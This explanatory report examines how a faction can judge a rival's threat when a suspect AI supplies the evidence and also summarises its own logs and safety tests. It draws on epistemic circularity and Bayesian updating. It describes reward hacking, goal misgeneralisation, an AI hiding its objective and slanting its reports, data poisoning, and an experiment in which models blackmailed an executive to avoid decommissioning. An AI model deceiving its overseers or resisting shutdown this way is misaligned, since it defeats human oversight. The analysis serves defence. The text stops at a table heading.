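# Relying on a distrusted AI to judge both a rival's threat and its own trustworthiness

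## The situation: one AI, two judgments

A state, agency or armed group in conflict with a human opponent may come to depend on an artificial intelligence (AI) system that it does not fully trust. This report calls the group the faction, its opponent the rival, and the system the suspect AI. The faction's gravest doubt is that the AI may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues objectives other than those its developers or users intended. To decide how far to rely on the AI, the faction needs some idea of whether the rival or the AI is the greater danger, but most of its evidence about both comes from the AI.

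Part of this problem is as old as intelligence work. In *AI and Expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers' delegation of "their senses and sense-making" to a service that can look where they cannot. A minister cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles, so intelligence officers gather the information and explain what it means. AI adds a second delegation, from the officers to a machine, and the minister may not know how much they have handed over.

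### A running case

Suppose a state fears that its neighbour is about to attack. The neighbour has moved troops towards the border and calls it an exercise. The state intercepts far more military messages than its few linguists can read, and its satellites take 40,000 pictures a day. So it has given the work to an AI, which translates the intercepts, picks out the images a person should look at, and drafts the weekly threat estimate for the cabinet.

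Some officials distrust the AI and have asked for its safety test results and its logs, which record what it did. These records are also too long for the staff to read, so the AI summarises them.

The cabinet must judge both how dangerous the rival is and how trustworthy the AI is. The AI's output enters into these judgments at five points.

| What the AI does | What reaches the officials | Judgment it enters |
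|---|---|---|
| Translates intercepts | One reading of an order that could mean "be ready" or "begin" | The rival's danger |
| Sorts imagery | 200 pictures out of 40,000 | The rival's danger |
| Drafts the threat estimate | A probability of attack, with some evidence at the top and some in an annex | The rival's danger |
| Summarises its own logs | A list of the actions that looked unusual | The AI's trustworthiness |
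| Summarises its own safety tests | A count of failures and a view of how serious they were | The AI's trustworthiness |

Some of these points are harder to check than others. A linguist can catch a bad translation by playing the recording. Bad sorting is harder to catch because every picture on the analyst's desk is genuine, and the ones wrongly left out are among the 39,800 that nobody opened. Summaries of logs and tests have the same weakness, since they can leave out something important even when every line is true.

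The two judgments also depend on each other. Suppose the officials test the AI by its record. Last month it forecast that the rival would bring up bridging equipment, and the rival did. But the officials know this from intercepts the AI translated and images it sorted, so the AI has in effect checked its own forecast. Philosophers use the term epistemic circularity for supporting a source's reliability with premises that rest on that source. In turn, the more the cabinet trusts the AI, the more weight it gives to the AI's next estimate of the threat.

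How serious the problem is depends on how much information the cabinet gets from sources other than the AI. The state probably has an embassy in the rival's capital, old files, and the raw recordings and images. A state with enough good linguists to read a fair share of the traffic has a much milder problem than one whose linguists have retired.

### Three reasons for distrust

Officials who say they distrust the AI may be worried about different things. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes between general unreliability, compromise by an adversary, and misalignment.

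The familiar worry is that the AI will make ordinary errors, such as mishearing a word on a noisy recording or mistaking a covered lorry for a missile launcher. These errors may not balance out. An AI that learned the rival's language mainly from newspapers might consistently make routine military jargon sound menacing. But this bias comes from the material and the model's limits, not from an attempt to reach a particular result. The officials can have their linguists check a random sample of intercepts, measure the bias and allow for it. A more capable model will usually make fewer such errors.

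Tampering is different because an adversary causes the errors on purpose, by corrupting the training data, planting instructions in documents that the AI reads, or altering the model itself. A rival preparing a surprise attack would want the AI to miss the preparations, while a rival that is bluffing would want it to exaggerate the threat.

Misalignment can come from training alone, without an outsider's involvement, and the CNAS paper describes two ways this happens. In reward hacking, a system learns to collect the reward without doing the task. Researchers once used human feedback to train a robotic arm to grasp objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp to the people watching through the camera. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is sound, but the system learns a different goal that happened to coincide with it during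 training. Another experiment trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. The agent learned to go right, so when the experimenters moved the coin, it ignored the coin and still ran to the right-hand end.

Neither system had any notion of deception. The AI in the running case could likewise produce a wrong threat estimate without intending to deceive anyone. CNAS suggests that models trained to produce analysis may come to optimise for appearing rigorous. Suppose that senior officers rated the AI's drafts during training and tended to give alarming drafts higher marks for seriousness. An AI that had learned to earn high marks would then overstate the danger every week, though nobody had wanted it to. It would be more worrying if the AI recognised that its objective differed from its users' and concealed the difference. CNAS considers this a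 real concern for current large language models, which have been trained on a great deal of human writing about strategy and deceit.

Tampering and misalignment both push the AI's errors towards whatever serves an objective, and in this sense the errors have a direction. Ordinary errors can be biased too, but not because the bias serves an objective. Let the estimate be *R* = *D* + *e*, where *D* is the rival's true danger and *e* is the error. Ordinarily *e* depends on things like static, cloud cover and gaps in the training data, and under tampering or misalignment it also depends on an objective.

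One objective can govern all five of the AI's tasks for the cabinet. Trouble with a dialect doesn't affect how the AI sorts pictures, and errors in the two tasks will probably be unrelated. But an AI with an objective of its own may slant the translation, the choice of pictures and the summary of its logs towards the same end, so that each seems to confirm the others. CNAS similarly warns that a misaligned system may take sustained, mutually reinforcing actions and may work against attempts to correct it. Sampling also becomes less informative, because an AI with the wrong objective can produce correct-looking work under test conditions. A more capable model may simply be better at pursuing the wrong objective.

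We can know that the errors have a direction without knowing which direction. A misaligned AI may have no stake in the conflict. If its only fault is a learned habit of making its own work look complete, its threat estimates might be quite good and its summaries of its own logs worthless. A single wrong translation is compatible with all three explanations.

Tampering and misalignment can be hard to tell apart in practice. CNAS notes that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one and that many of the same detection tools apply to both. The difference still matters to the faction, because proof that the rival had tampered with the AI would also be evidence about the rival's skill and perhaps its intentions, whereas proof that the AI had gone wrong in training would not.

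### How close this is to present practice

Most of the running case describes work that American intelligence agencies already give to AI. The Aspen Institute (2024) reported that by late 2024 the CIA was using AI for translation, transcription and the first sorting of content. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* cites Trey Whitworth, a former director of the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping, as saying that AI is thoroughly changing imagery work, including video analysis that once took a lot of manual effort.

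Using AI to draft assessments is the newer step. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) covers a speech on 9 April 2026 by the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis. He said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment, and would flag trends for analysts to review. The CIA had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human took part in writing it. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

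An AI that summarises its own logs and safety tests goes beyond what Ellis announced. The closest plan in his speech is for the AI coworkers to compare drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards, its rules for sound analysis. The same tools would then help both to write an assessment and to check it. That is a step towards an AI reporting on its own loyalty, but still some way short of it.

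The separate stages of the running case may not last either. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes replacing the traditional sequence of collection, analysis and dissemination with a system that runs all three at once. In such a system, people would handle evidence between AI steps less often.

CIA leaders insist that people will stay in charge. Ellis said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". The director, John Ratcliffe (2026), said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* that "only people can decide which path to follow". Both statements could be true of the running case, where the cabinet makes all its decisions itself but bases them on 200 pictures and one reading of an ambiguous verb. Human control over decisions is worth having, but it does not give the people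 in control a separate view of the facts.

The running case simplifies by having only one AI. Ellis said the CIA wants to use several vendors so that no single company can constrain its operations. Whether models from different vendors would give independent judgments is a separate question.

Policy is moving towards relying on AI more, and sooner. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the intelligence agencies to buy AI faster. Ratcliffe promised "smart risks" and said that no approach to new technology is free of risk.

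The Pentagon has gone further and compared the two dangers. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, told its senior leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define the phrase, which appears in a paragraph about adoption rates and cycle times and could just about mean imperfect agreement among offices. CNAS takes it to mean the alignment of AI systems. That is the more natural reading, but the wording is too loose to count as a considered verdict on misaligned AI.

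On that reading, the sentence is a judgment about whether the rival or the AI is the greater danger. The published strategy doesn't estimate either danger, but the judgment may still be correct. If a rival would gain a decisive advantage by adopting AI first, delay is dangerous, and CNAS itself calls the urgency appropriate while arguing that alignment will matter more as systems improve. But judging how fast a rival is moving depends on intelligence, and the same strategy puts more intelligence through AI by ordering officials to open up intelligence data for AI use within 30 days.

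It also makes the AI's reliability harder to judge. Vendors must be able to supply their latest models within 30 days of public release, so what officials have learned about one model may soon apply only to an older version. The department must also remove "blockers" from a list of processes that includes testing and certification.

### The AI as an insider

One response is to treat the AI as agencies treat their own staff. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that AI models now fit the official American concept of an insider, someone with authorised access who may use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. Models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. But most insider-risk rules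 refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover an AI. The memo recommends testing models under adversarial conditions that resemble their actual use, monitoring them continuously once they are in use, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if a model evaded the tests and monitoring.

This approach is attractive because the rules for humans already cover unintended harm, so an agency does not have to settle whether an AI has intentions. However, the memo's claim that the two risks are "functionally indistinguishable" seems too strong. The harms it discusses are mostly leaks, sabotage and theft, which tend to leave evidence, whereas a slanted threat estimate may leave none. The closest human parallel is Ana Montes, whom the memo mentions only for her access to secrets. As a senior Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, she helped advise Washington on how dangerous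 Cuba was while she was spying for Cuba. Monitoring also helps only if someone other than the insider reads the results, and in the running case the suspect AI summarises its own logs.

There is no public case of a misaligned AI deliberately distorting a state's threat estimate. The nearest known incident, a chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship's cargo in the spring of 2026, was by all appearances an ordinary error. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) recounts the incident from CNN's reporting.

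The evidence for misalignment comes mainly from experiments. In a June 2025 experiment described by CNAS, Anthropic researchers gave leading models access to a fictional company's email. The models learned that an executive was having an affair and that they faced decommissioning, and they regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the set-up unrealistic, with some justification, and CNAS judged in March 2026 that misalignment had so far been more severe in experiments than in real use. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that behaviour in adversarial tests does not show what a model will do in practice.

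The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring, because governments classify their threat estimates and a skilful distortion would look like an honest mistake or pass unnoticed. But secrecy is not evidence that such cases exist, and if officials treated a clean record as a sign of successful concealment, nothing could refute their suspicion.

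## Why a source cannot certify itself

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it ridiculous to settle doubts about a man's honesty by asking the man himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the man would call himself honest whether he was or not. Reid was criticizing philosophers such as Descartes, who had tried to prove by reasoning that human reason is trustworthy. Reid thought their proofs, like the man's answer, relied on the source in question.

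A cabinet would probably see the problem with asking the AI whether it was loyal, but it might miss the similar problem with trusting the AI after ten weeks of accurate-looking reports about bridging equipment. William Alston, the American philosopher who gave epistemic circularity its present meaning, was interested in this less obvious kind.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines checking a large sample of the beliefs people form by looking and listening, and finding that 97% are true. It seems to follow that sense perception is reliable, but the checks themselves rely on perception. If you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I confirm it by going to look. If I set up a camera instead, someone still has to look at the photographs. Whenever I accept one of the premises, I take the reliability of perception for granted in practice, even if I have never told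 myself that perception is reliable. This makes the argument epistemically circular, even though its conclusion is not among its premises, as it is in "p, therefore p".

### The fuel gauge and the knight

In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) discusses two simple cases of this mistake, the first from Jonathan Vogel (2000) and the second his own.

Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think it reliable. She cannot see into the tank or remember when she last filled it. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and notes that the reading was correct. On the second day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she credits the gauge with a perfect record and concludes that it is reliable. This is called bootstrapping, which means building a favourable track record for a source by counting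 its own unchecked reports as correct.

Raymond is visiting an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond meets an islander, doesn't know which kind he is, and asks whether he is a knight. The man says yes, and Raymond believes him. Accepting a source's direct statement that it is reliable is called self-verification.

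The cabinet could use either method with its AI. Suppose the AI makes a forecast every week, and a clerk marks it right or wrong from the following week's intercepts, which the AI has translated. After ten weeks the clerk reports ten out of ten. This is Roxanne's method, because the AI supplies both the forecasts and the evidence used to check them. The cabinet would be using Raymond's method if it asked the AI whether it had any objective of its own and accepted the answer that it had none. Accepting the AI's summary of its own safety tests is similar. If the summary says "three failures, none serious", the AI is assessing its own reliability, even if nobody asked it to directly.

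The two methods fail in different ways. Roxanne's method cannot give an unfavourable result, because any reading counts as another success. As Barnett points out, there is therefore no value in carrying it out. Raymond might have heard "no", since a fool picks his answers at random. A "yes" is therefore weak evidence that the man is a knight, but not nearly enough for Raymond to believe it.

The clerk's record is slightly better evidence than Roxanne's, because the clerk compares a forecast with a later report that could contradict it, while Roxanne compares each reading with a belief she took from that same reading. An AI that made many random errors would forecast bridges one week and find no trace of them the next. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of eyesight, randomly unreliable eyes would give us many inconsistent beliefs, so we would not think them reliable, but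 we might go on trusting eyes that were systematically unreliable. So ten out of ten is some evidence that the AI is not careless, but almost none against tampering or misalignment, where one objective may shape both the forecast and the report that confirms it. It also doesn't rule out an ordinary but consistent bias, such as a habit of reading routine jargon as menacing.

### Where the fuel-gauge argument breaks

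Almost everyone agrees that Roxanne has not learned that her gauge is reliable, but it is harder to say where she went wrong. Barnett breaks her reasoning into four steps, which the cabinet's reasoning shares. A belief is "justified" here if the person has good enough grounds to hold it.

| Step | Roxanne | The cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She is justified in believing that the tank is full on day one. | It is justified in believing that the rival moved bridging equipment in week one. |
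| 2 | If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge was correct that day. | If so, it is justified in believing that the AI was correct that week. |
| 3 | If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge made no errors in ten days. | If so, it is justified in believing that the AI made no errors in ten weeks. |
| 4 | If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable. | If so, it is justified in believing that the AI is reliable. |

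Anyone who accepts all four steps has to accept that bootstrapping works. Many philosophers want to keep step 1, because they think we can sometimes trust a source without first checking it. To avoid that conclusion, they have to give up one of the other three steps.

Step 2 looks hard to reject. Roxanne believes that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads "full". If both are true, the gauge is correct. Someone who rejects the step must say that she is justified in believing both claims but has no justification for believing that the gauge is correct, even though this follows from them.

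If I see a red wall, I cannot infer from its colour that it is not a white wall under a red lamp, since the two would look the same to me. So a belief can be justified without its justification extending to everything that follows from it. But it seems that I need some other ground for ruling out the lamp if I am to believe that the wall is red, and Roxanne has no other ground for thinking the gauge correct. If she believes that the tank is full, it makes no sense for her to suspend judgment about whether the gauge is correct today, and even less to believe that it is wrong. The remaining view is that no attitude she took would be justified, which James Pryor has told Barnett he would accept. In the cabinet's case, the minutes would record, on the AI's word, that the rival has moved its bridges, and also that ministers have no justified view on whether the AI was right.

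A critic of step 3 can point out that small risks add up. I may be justified in believing each sentence of a long book and still doubt that the whole book is free of mistakes. But over only ten daily readings, the risk stays small. A gauge that is right 99.9% of the time will get all ten right about 99% of the time, whereas one that shows one of five possible readings at random will do so about once in ten million tries.

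The same number is a problem for anyone who rejects step 4, and Barnett thinks Jonathan Weisberg's account of bootstrapping is most naturally read as rejecting it. On this view, Roxanne would be justified in believing that the gauge was right ten times out of ten and also justified in having no opinion about its reliability, even though a guessing gauge would almost never do so well.

The cabinet has a reason to doubt step 4 that Roxanne lacks. The one-in-ten-million figure assumes that an unreliable source guesses, but a misaligned AI might be very accurate about bridging equipment and slanted about the rival's intentions. Even a real record of success on bridges would therefore not show that it was reliable in general. However, this doesn't establish that step 4 is where the reasoning fails, because the cabinet could still bootstrap its way to the narrower conclusion that the AI is reliable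 about bridges, which would also be unjustified.

Barnett rejects step 1. On his view, Roxanne was never justified in believing that the tank was full, so she had no premise to reason from. He defends a general principle that we are justified in trusting a source only if we have prior justification for believing that it is reliable. "Prior" here means that this justification must not rest on the source's own reports, not that it must come earlier in time. Apart from the puzzle about Roxanne, his main reason is that an unreliable source may well be wrong about any particular matter. If I have no grounds for thinking that a source is reliable, I have no grounds for ruling out that it is unreliable and making a mistake right now.

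If we applied the principle to our own eyes and memories, we might have to stop believing almost everything. Barnett avoids this by treating a person's own faculties differently from outside sources such as gauges and witnesses, though he sketches this distinction more than he defends it. The faction doesn't need to settle that debate, because an AI is an outside source on any ordinary version of the distinction.

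### The AI's word on the rival and on itself

If Barnett is right, believing a doubtful source about its own reliability is the same mistake as believing it about anything else. I think this is the most useful result in the debate for a faction, because it goes against a natural habit. Ministers who would dismiss the AI's assurance that it is loyal may still believe its threat estimate. Without independent grounds for thinking the AI reliable, they are no more entitled to believe the estimate than the assurance. The clerk's record went wrong in the first week, well before anyone drew a conclusion from it.

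In this argument, to trust a source is to believe something because the source reports it, without other good reasons. If the embassy's military attaché has also seen the bridges, ministers can believe in them without trusting the AI. Barnett does not tell ministers to ignore the AI, since ignoring a source makes sense only if we know that it is no better than chance. When we are unsure, its report deserves a weight that reflects its expected reliability, which is the chance that it is right, averaged over everything the source might turn out to be.

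A cabinet is more likely to come to trust an AI gradually than to declare it reliable after ten good weeks. Barnett describes Alice, who meets a man she knows is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. She has no reason to favour either possibility. She asks whether it will rain, and he says yes. She doesn't quite believe him, but she now thinks rain is a little more likely than not. If it rains, he must be a knight, so she also thinks it a little more likely than not that he is one. But she has learned nothing about the man or the weather. An official makes the same mistake every week if they give each of the AI's reports slightly more credit than is justified, then trust the AI slightly more because its reports seem to be holding up. This is harder to catch than Roxanne's error because no single step looks rash.

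The AI's word on itself and its word on the rival do not always deserve exactly the same credit, even on Barnett's account. He imagines a visitor named Carol to an island that has only knights and fools, in equal numbers as far as she knows. She asks one islander whether a second is a knight. He says yes, and she should now be 75% confident that the second man is a knight. She then considers what it would be worth if the first man called himself a knight. A knight would certainly do so and a fool would do so half the time, so starting from even odds her confidence should be

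½ ÷ (½ + ¼) = ⅔.

The fool is as error-prone about himself as about anyone else. When he misjudges another man, he may call a knight a fool or a fool a knight, but when he misjudges himself, he always calls himself a knight. Barnett treats this difference as a complication rather than the root of the problem, and he shows that it can be reversed for a source that already deserves a lot of credit.

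The possibility that the source is deceptive makes more difference. Suppose the source might be always right, right half the time or always wrong, and that each seems equally likely. It reports that it is always right, which is what it would say if it were always right or always wrong. The chance of each of those two cases rises from a third to 40%, and the chance that it is right half the time falls to 20%. We should then be more confident that the source is either always right or always wrong, but exactly as unsure as before whether to believe it. Real systems don't fit these three cases neatly, and a misaligned AI would be right about most things. But officials who worry about concealment should expect an AI that has something to hide to report no problems with itself.

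There may also be particular reasons to think an AI is less reliable on one subject than on another. For example, its only fault may be a habit of making its own work look complete. Under Barnett's principle, the AI's claims aren't trusted by default on either subject. Trusting it more on one than on the other requires evidence that doesn't come from the AI alone.

### The case for allowing some circularity

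Philosophers who defend circular support argue that it is hard to avoid. Alston argues that we probably have no way to show that perception is reliable without using perception. We could cite the successful predictions of people who rely on their senses, but we use our senses to check those predictions. He calls a source "basic" if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability would need premises drawn from that source, and he thinks it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are basic too. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* (Steup, 2013) argues the point for memory and adds that if circularity were always vicious, nobody could give a good argument for the reliability of anything, even a car.

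A complete ban on circular support might rule out too much. One version, which goes back to Richard Fumerton, is the "No Self-Support" principle: nobody can come to be justified in believing a source reliable by trusting that very source. The support for any belief ultimately rests on a few fundamental sources. If the principle holds, we can never justifiably believe that those sources are reliable. A reflective person who noticed this would seem unjustified in trusting them, or anything that rests on them, and would end up with no justified beliefs at all. James Van Cleve sees the same choice, and would rather accept that knowledge of our own reliability comes more easily than we would like than that knowledge is impossible.

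Alston thinks a perceptual belief can be justified simply because it arises from experience in the normal way, provided we have no overriding reason to doubt it. On his view, we do not first have to be justified in believing that perception is reliable. If he is right, the premises of the goldfinch argument can be justified on their own and can then support the conclusion, even if the argument is circular.

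Michael Bergmann argues in *Externalist Responses to Skepticism* that any moderate theory of justification will face the awkward questions that critics put to circular reasoning, so the critics cannot claim an advantage by rejecting it. In other work, which Bondy (2011) quotes in *Against epistemic circularity*, Bergmann proposes that circular support is worthless to a person who seriously doubts the source or ought to, and harmless otherwise. A person seriously doubts a source if she disbelieves in its trustworthiness or withholds judgment about it. His example of worthless support is a juror who doubts a witness, hears that the witness has been calling himself trustworthy, and declares the matter settled.

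### What these defences offer a faction with doubts

Defenders of circular arguments offer the faction very little, and they explain why. Alston writes that someone who really doubted the conclusion of a circular argument could not rationally be convinced by it, "if he kept his wits about him", because he would doubt the premises too. His account of justified perception makes an exception for overriding reasons to the contrary, and evidence that an AI may be misaligned looks like such a reason. Bergmann's line puts the officials who distrust the AI in the same position as the juror. According to the abstract of *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), he concedes that circular beliefs cannot answer a person's doubts about her own faculties, and he defends them partly on the ground that people rarely have such doubts, but the faction does doubt its AI.

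The argument from scepticism does not apply to the AI either. If we stopped trusting perception, we would have nothing left, which is a strong reason to look for a way to permit that trust. A cabinet that stopped trusting its AI would lose a great deal, possibly including its only warning of an attack, but it would still have its members' own senses, its embassy and its linguists. The AI is not a basic source in Alston's sense as long as a person can play the recording and hear what the officer said.

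This could change if the last linguists retire and the agency stops keeping raw recordings. Every argument for the AI's reliability might then need premises from the AI. Even so, I don't think it would deserve the allowance we make for perception. We make that allowance because we cannot do without perception and have no special reason to suspect it. The cabinet would have made itself dependent on the AI while still suspecting it, and becoming dependent on a source does not answer doubts about it.

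Bergmann's test also covers officials who have no doubts about the AI but should, so a minister cannot justify relying on the circular record by declining to read the safety literature. It is harder to say whether an official who has read it and puts the chance of misalignment at 5% may count the ten-week record in the AI's favour. She thinks the AI is probably sound, so she doesn't seriously doubt it in Bergmann's sense.

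Bondy would say no, because he thinks a circular argument is worthless even to someone who has no doubts. Someone with a heavy cold learns nothing about the milk by sniffing it, since it would smell the same to her if it were sour. The same objection applies to the clerk's ten out of ten if an AI with the wrong objective would have produced it too. Bondy's later paper, *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, adds that when we have independent grounds for believing in a source, those grounds provide all the support and the circular argument adds none. This seems right for the official with the 5% doubt. Her confidence may be reasonable if it rests on tests that people ran and read for themselves, but the clerk's record should reduce only the small part of her doubt that concerns random error.

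Hilary Kornblith offers a defence of circular arguments that some experienced officials might find appealing. He imagines someone with an unconscious feel for which sources are good, who uses circular arguments only to support those. Her conclusions would be reliable, so on some theories they would be justified. Bondy replies that the credit belongs to her feel for sources, not to the circular argument. It is also doubtful that anyone has such a feel for concealed misalignment. People usually develop one by finding out when they were wrong, and officials who see the rival mainly through the AI would seldom find out.

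The faction's best hope is Steup's distinction between three kinds of bootstrapping. Foolish bootstrapping is using a crystal ball to confirm the crystal ball, and dogmatic bootstrapping is believing a witness is reliable because he says so. The benign kind is examining a witness's testimony critically when there is plenty of it. The cabinet has plenty of testimony from the AI, so it can compare the translation of an order in March with that of the reply in April, or have the same recording translated twice, weeks apart. It can also check whether the AI's account makes military sense, for instance whether a force that is supposedly about to attack has brought enough fuel.

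This kind of examination is worth doing. If two of the AI's reports contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the officials can know that without trusting either. Passing the examination is weaker evidence than failing it, because we'd expect coherent reports both from an accurate AI and from one whose errors all serve one end. The fuel question is a better test than the translations because the officials can use their own knowledge of how armies move, and to that extent the test is not circular. But if the fuel figures also come from the AI, the officials have tested only whether its reports are consistent with each other.

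### Is every intelligence service circular in the same way?

An official who wants to keep using the AI may object that if circularity rules out the AI, it should also rule out intelligence services. Ministers have always learned about foreign threats from these services, and have learned how good the services are largely from the services themselves.

Part of the objection is correct. A minister who hears about the rival from one service, and about the service's performance from its own annual review, is in Roxanne's position. If she has no other grounds for confidence in the service, its favorable review of itself should not give her any. AI did not create this problem, and a government that has never had an outsider check its service's record has no grounds to think itself better off than one that relies on a machine.

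The comparison fails for most services because a service contains more than one source. Its employees have different information and different careers to protect, and some of them will say so when a colleague is wrong. Ministers also hear from diplomats, allies and newspapers, and a war that the service had ruled out would be hard to miss, so they usually have some grounds for confidence besides the service's own reports. An AI that translates the intercepts, picks the pictures and drafts the estimate may have replaced several people who could have contradicted one another.

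If a linguist checks the AI's translation, the cabinet has to trust the linguist, or find someone to check her too. Alston accepts that the checking has to stop at some point. He compares justifying a belief to tying something down with a rope. We can tie down any particular belief as securely as we like, but we can't also tie down the rope, and the rope that holds that one, and so on forever. The faction doesn't need an endless series of checks, because it has a specific reason to doubt the AI and, in the ordinary case, no comparable reason to doubt that a linguist can hear the difference between "be ready" and "begin".

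If the agency found a reason to doubt the linguist, it would give the recordings to someone else. It would not clear her based on reports that only she had written, or accept her summary of her own telephone records. The faction can apply the same rule to the AI without first settling how anyone can know anything.

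## What one report says about the rival and about the AI

A cabinet that can neither believe its AI outright nor ignore it has to decide how much a report is worth. Barnett's measure, expected reliability, has a simple formula, which weights each possible level of reliability *n* by its probability and adds up the results:

ER = Σ *n* × Pr(Rel = *n*)

Rel is the source's reliability, the chance that what it reports is true. Barnett's example is a source that is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing. A perfect source is right every time and a guesser half the time, so

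ER = ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = ¾.

If this source reports that *p* is true, and we had no view about *p* before, we should be 75% confident of it.

Any higher confidence would repeat Alice's mistake on the island. If ministers treated each of the source's answers as 90% likely to be true, they would have to be 80% sure that the source was perfect (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%). But they started out only 50% sure of that and have checked nothing.

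### When "yes" and "no" deserve different weight

The step from "this source is right three times in four" to "this claim is 75% likely" holds only under what Barnett calls the neutrality condition. The source's "yes" must be exactly as credible as its "no":

Pr(*p* | S(*p*)) = Pr(not-*p* | S(not-*p*))

Here S(*p*) means that the source reports *p*. Barnett proves that the condition can fail only if *p* was already more or less likely than not, or if the source is biased, as a medical test is when it gives more false positives than false negatives. For an unbiased source, he gives a formula that allows for the starting probability:

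Pr(*p* | S(*p*)) = ER × Pr(*p*) ÷ [ER × Pr(*p*) + (1 − ER) × Pr(not-*p*)]

With an expected reliability of ¾ and a claim that started at 30%, the answer is about 56%.

A motive to alarm is a form of bias, so this formula does not cover it. If Barnett's guesser is replaced with an alarmist that always reports danger, and danger and safety start out equally likely, the alarmist is still right half the time and the expected reliability is still ¾. The source may be perfect or an alarmist, and the danger may be real or not, which gives four equally likely cases. Three of them produce an alarm, and the danger is real in two of those three, so an alarm has a ⅔ chance of being true. Only the perfect source ever reports safety, so a report of safety is certain to be true. The ¾ figure is therefore too high for an alarm and too low for a report of safety.

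### An alarm, worked through

Suppose the cabinet in the running case starts with a 0.3 probability that the rival is dangerous and a 0.7 probability that the AI is honest, and treats the two as independent. An honest AI here is one whose reports follow the evidence. Intercepts can still mislead it, so it raises the alarm with probability 0.9 if the rival is dangerous and 0.1 if not. A dishonest AI raises the alarm with probability 0.95 whether or not the rival is dangerous. An AI that had learned to earn high marks with alarming drafts would count as dishonest, even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

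| Rival | AI | Probability before the report | Chance of an alarm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Honest | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.1890 |
| Dangerous | Dishonest | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.0855 |
| Harmless | Honest | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.0490 |
| Harmless | Dishonest | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.1995 |

The AI raises the alarm. The products add up to 0.523, which was the overall chance of an alarm, and dividing by that total gives the new probabilities:

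Danger: (0.1890 + 0.0855) ÷ 0.523 ≈ 0.52

Honesty: (0.1890 + 0.0490) ÷ 0.523 ≈ 0.46

Revising both beliefs together based on the same report is called joint updating. A cabinet that trusted the AI would leave out the dishonest rows and put the probability of danger at 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79.

The alarm is evidence that the AI is dishonest, because a dishonest AI was more likely to raise it. Given what the cabinet believed about the rival, an honest AI would have raised the alarm with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, while the probability for a dishonest AI was 0.95, nearly three times as high. The odds that the AI is honest therefore fall from 7:3 to about 5:6.

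The 0.34 is low mainly because the cabinet thought the rival was probably harmless. The less the cabinet expected a threat, the more an alarm lowers its trust in the AI. An honest AI that correctly warned of a wholly unexpected attack would therefore be trusted less, and the cabinet can't remove this drawback of distrust by arithmetic.

If the AI had sent a reassuring report instead, the probability that the rival is dangerous would have fallen to about 0.05, and the probability that the AI is honest would have risen to about 0.97. The reassuring report is so credible here because a dishonest AI would send one only one time in twenty. It would be less credible if a dishonest AI had something to gain from keeping the cabinet calm.

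### Scoring the alarm as a success

Suppose the cabinet accepts the 0.79. A week later, the clerk who keeps the AI's record marks the alarm as correct, because everyone now agrees that the rival is dangerous. An honest AI is right 90% of the time. The dishonest one is right only 32% of the time, mostly when it raises its usual alarm and the rival really is dangerous. On those figures, one report marked correct raises the probability that the AI is honest from 0.70 to 0.87, when it should have fallen to 0.46.

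The clerk has repeated Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge, because the only evidence that the alarm was correct is the alarm itself. The clerk is also wrong to count a correct alarm as evidence that the AI is honest, and this would be a mistake even if the rival's army crossed the border and proved the AI right. A confirmed alarm should slightly lower the probability that the AI is honest, to 0.69, because a dishonest AI would almost certainly have raised the same alarm. A confirmed false alarm should lower it to 0.20.

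Repeated alarms widen the gap. Suppose the AI raises the alarm every week, and an honest AI's errors in different weeks are unrelated. A cabinet that trusts the AI raises its probability of danger from 0.79 after the first alarm to 0.97 after the second and above 0.99 after the third. With joint updating, the probability of danger rises from 0.52 to 0.56 and then stops rising. By the tenth alarm in a row, it has fallen back to 0.50, and the probability that the AI is honest has fallen to 0.29. Even if the rival were dangerous, an honest AI would probably have missed one week in ten, so an unbroken run of alarms is slightly more likely to come from a dishonest one.

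### What the result depends on

The table changes one starting figure at a time and leaves the others as they were.

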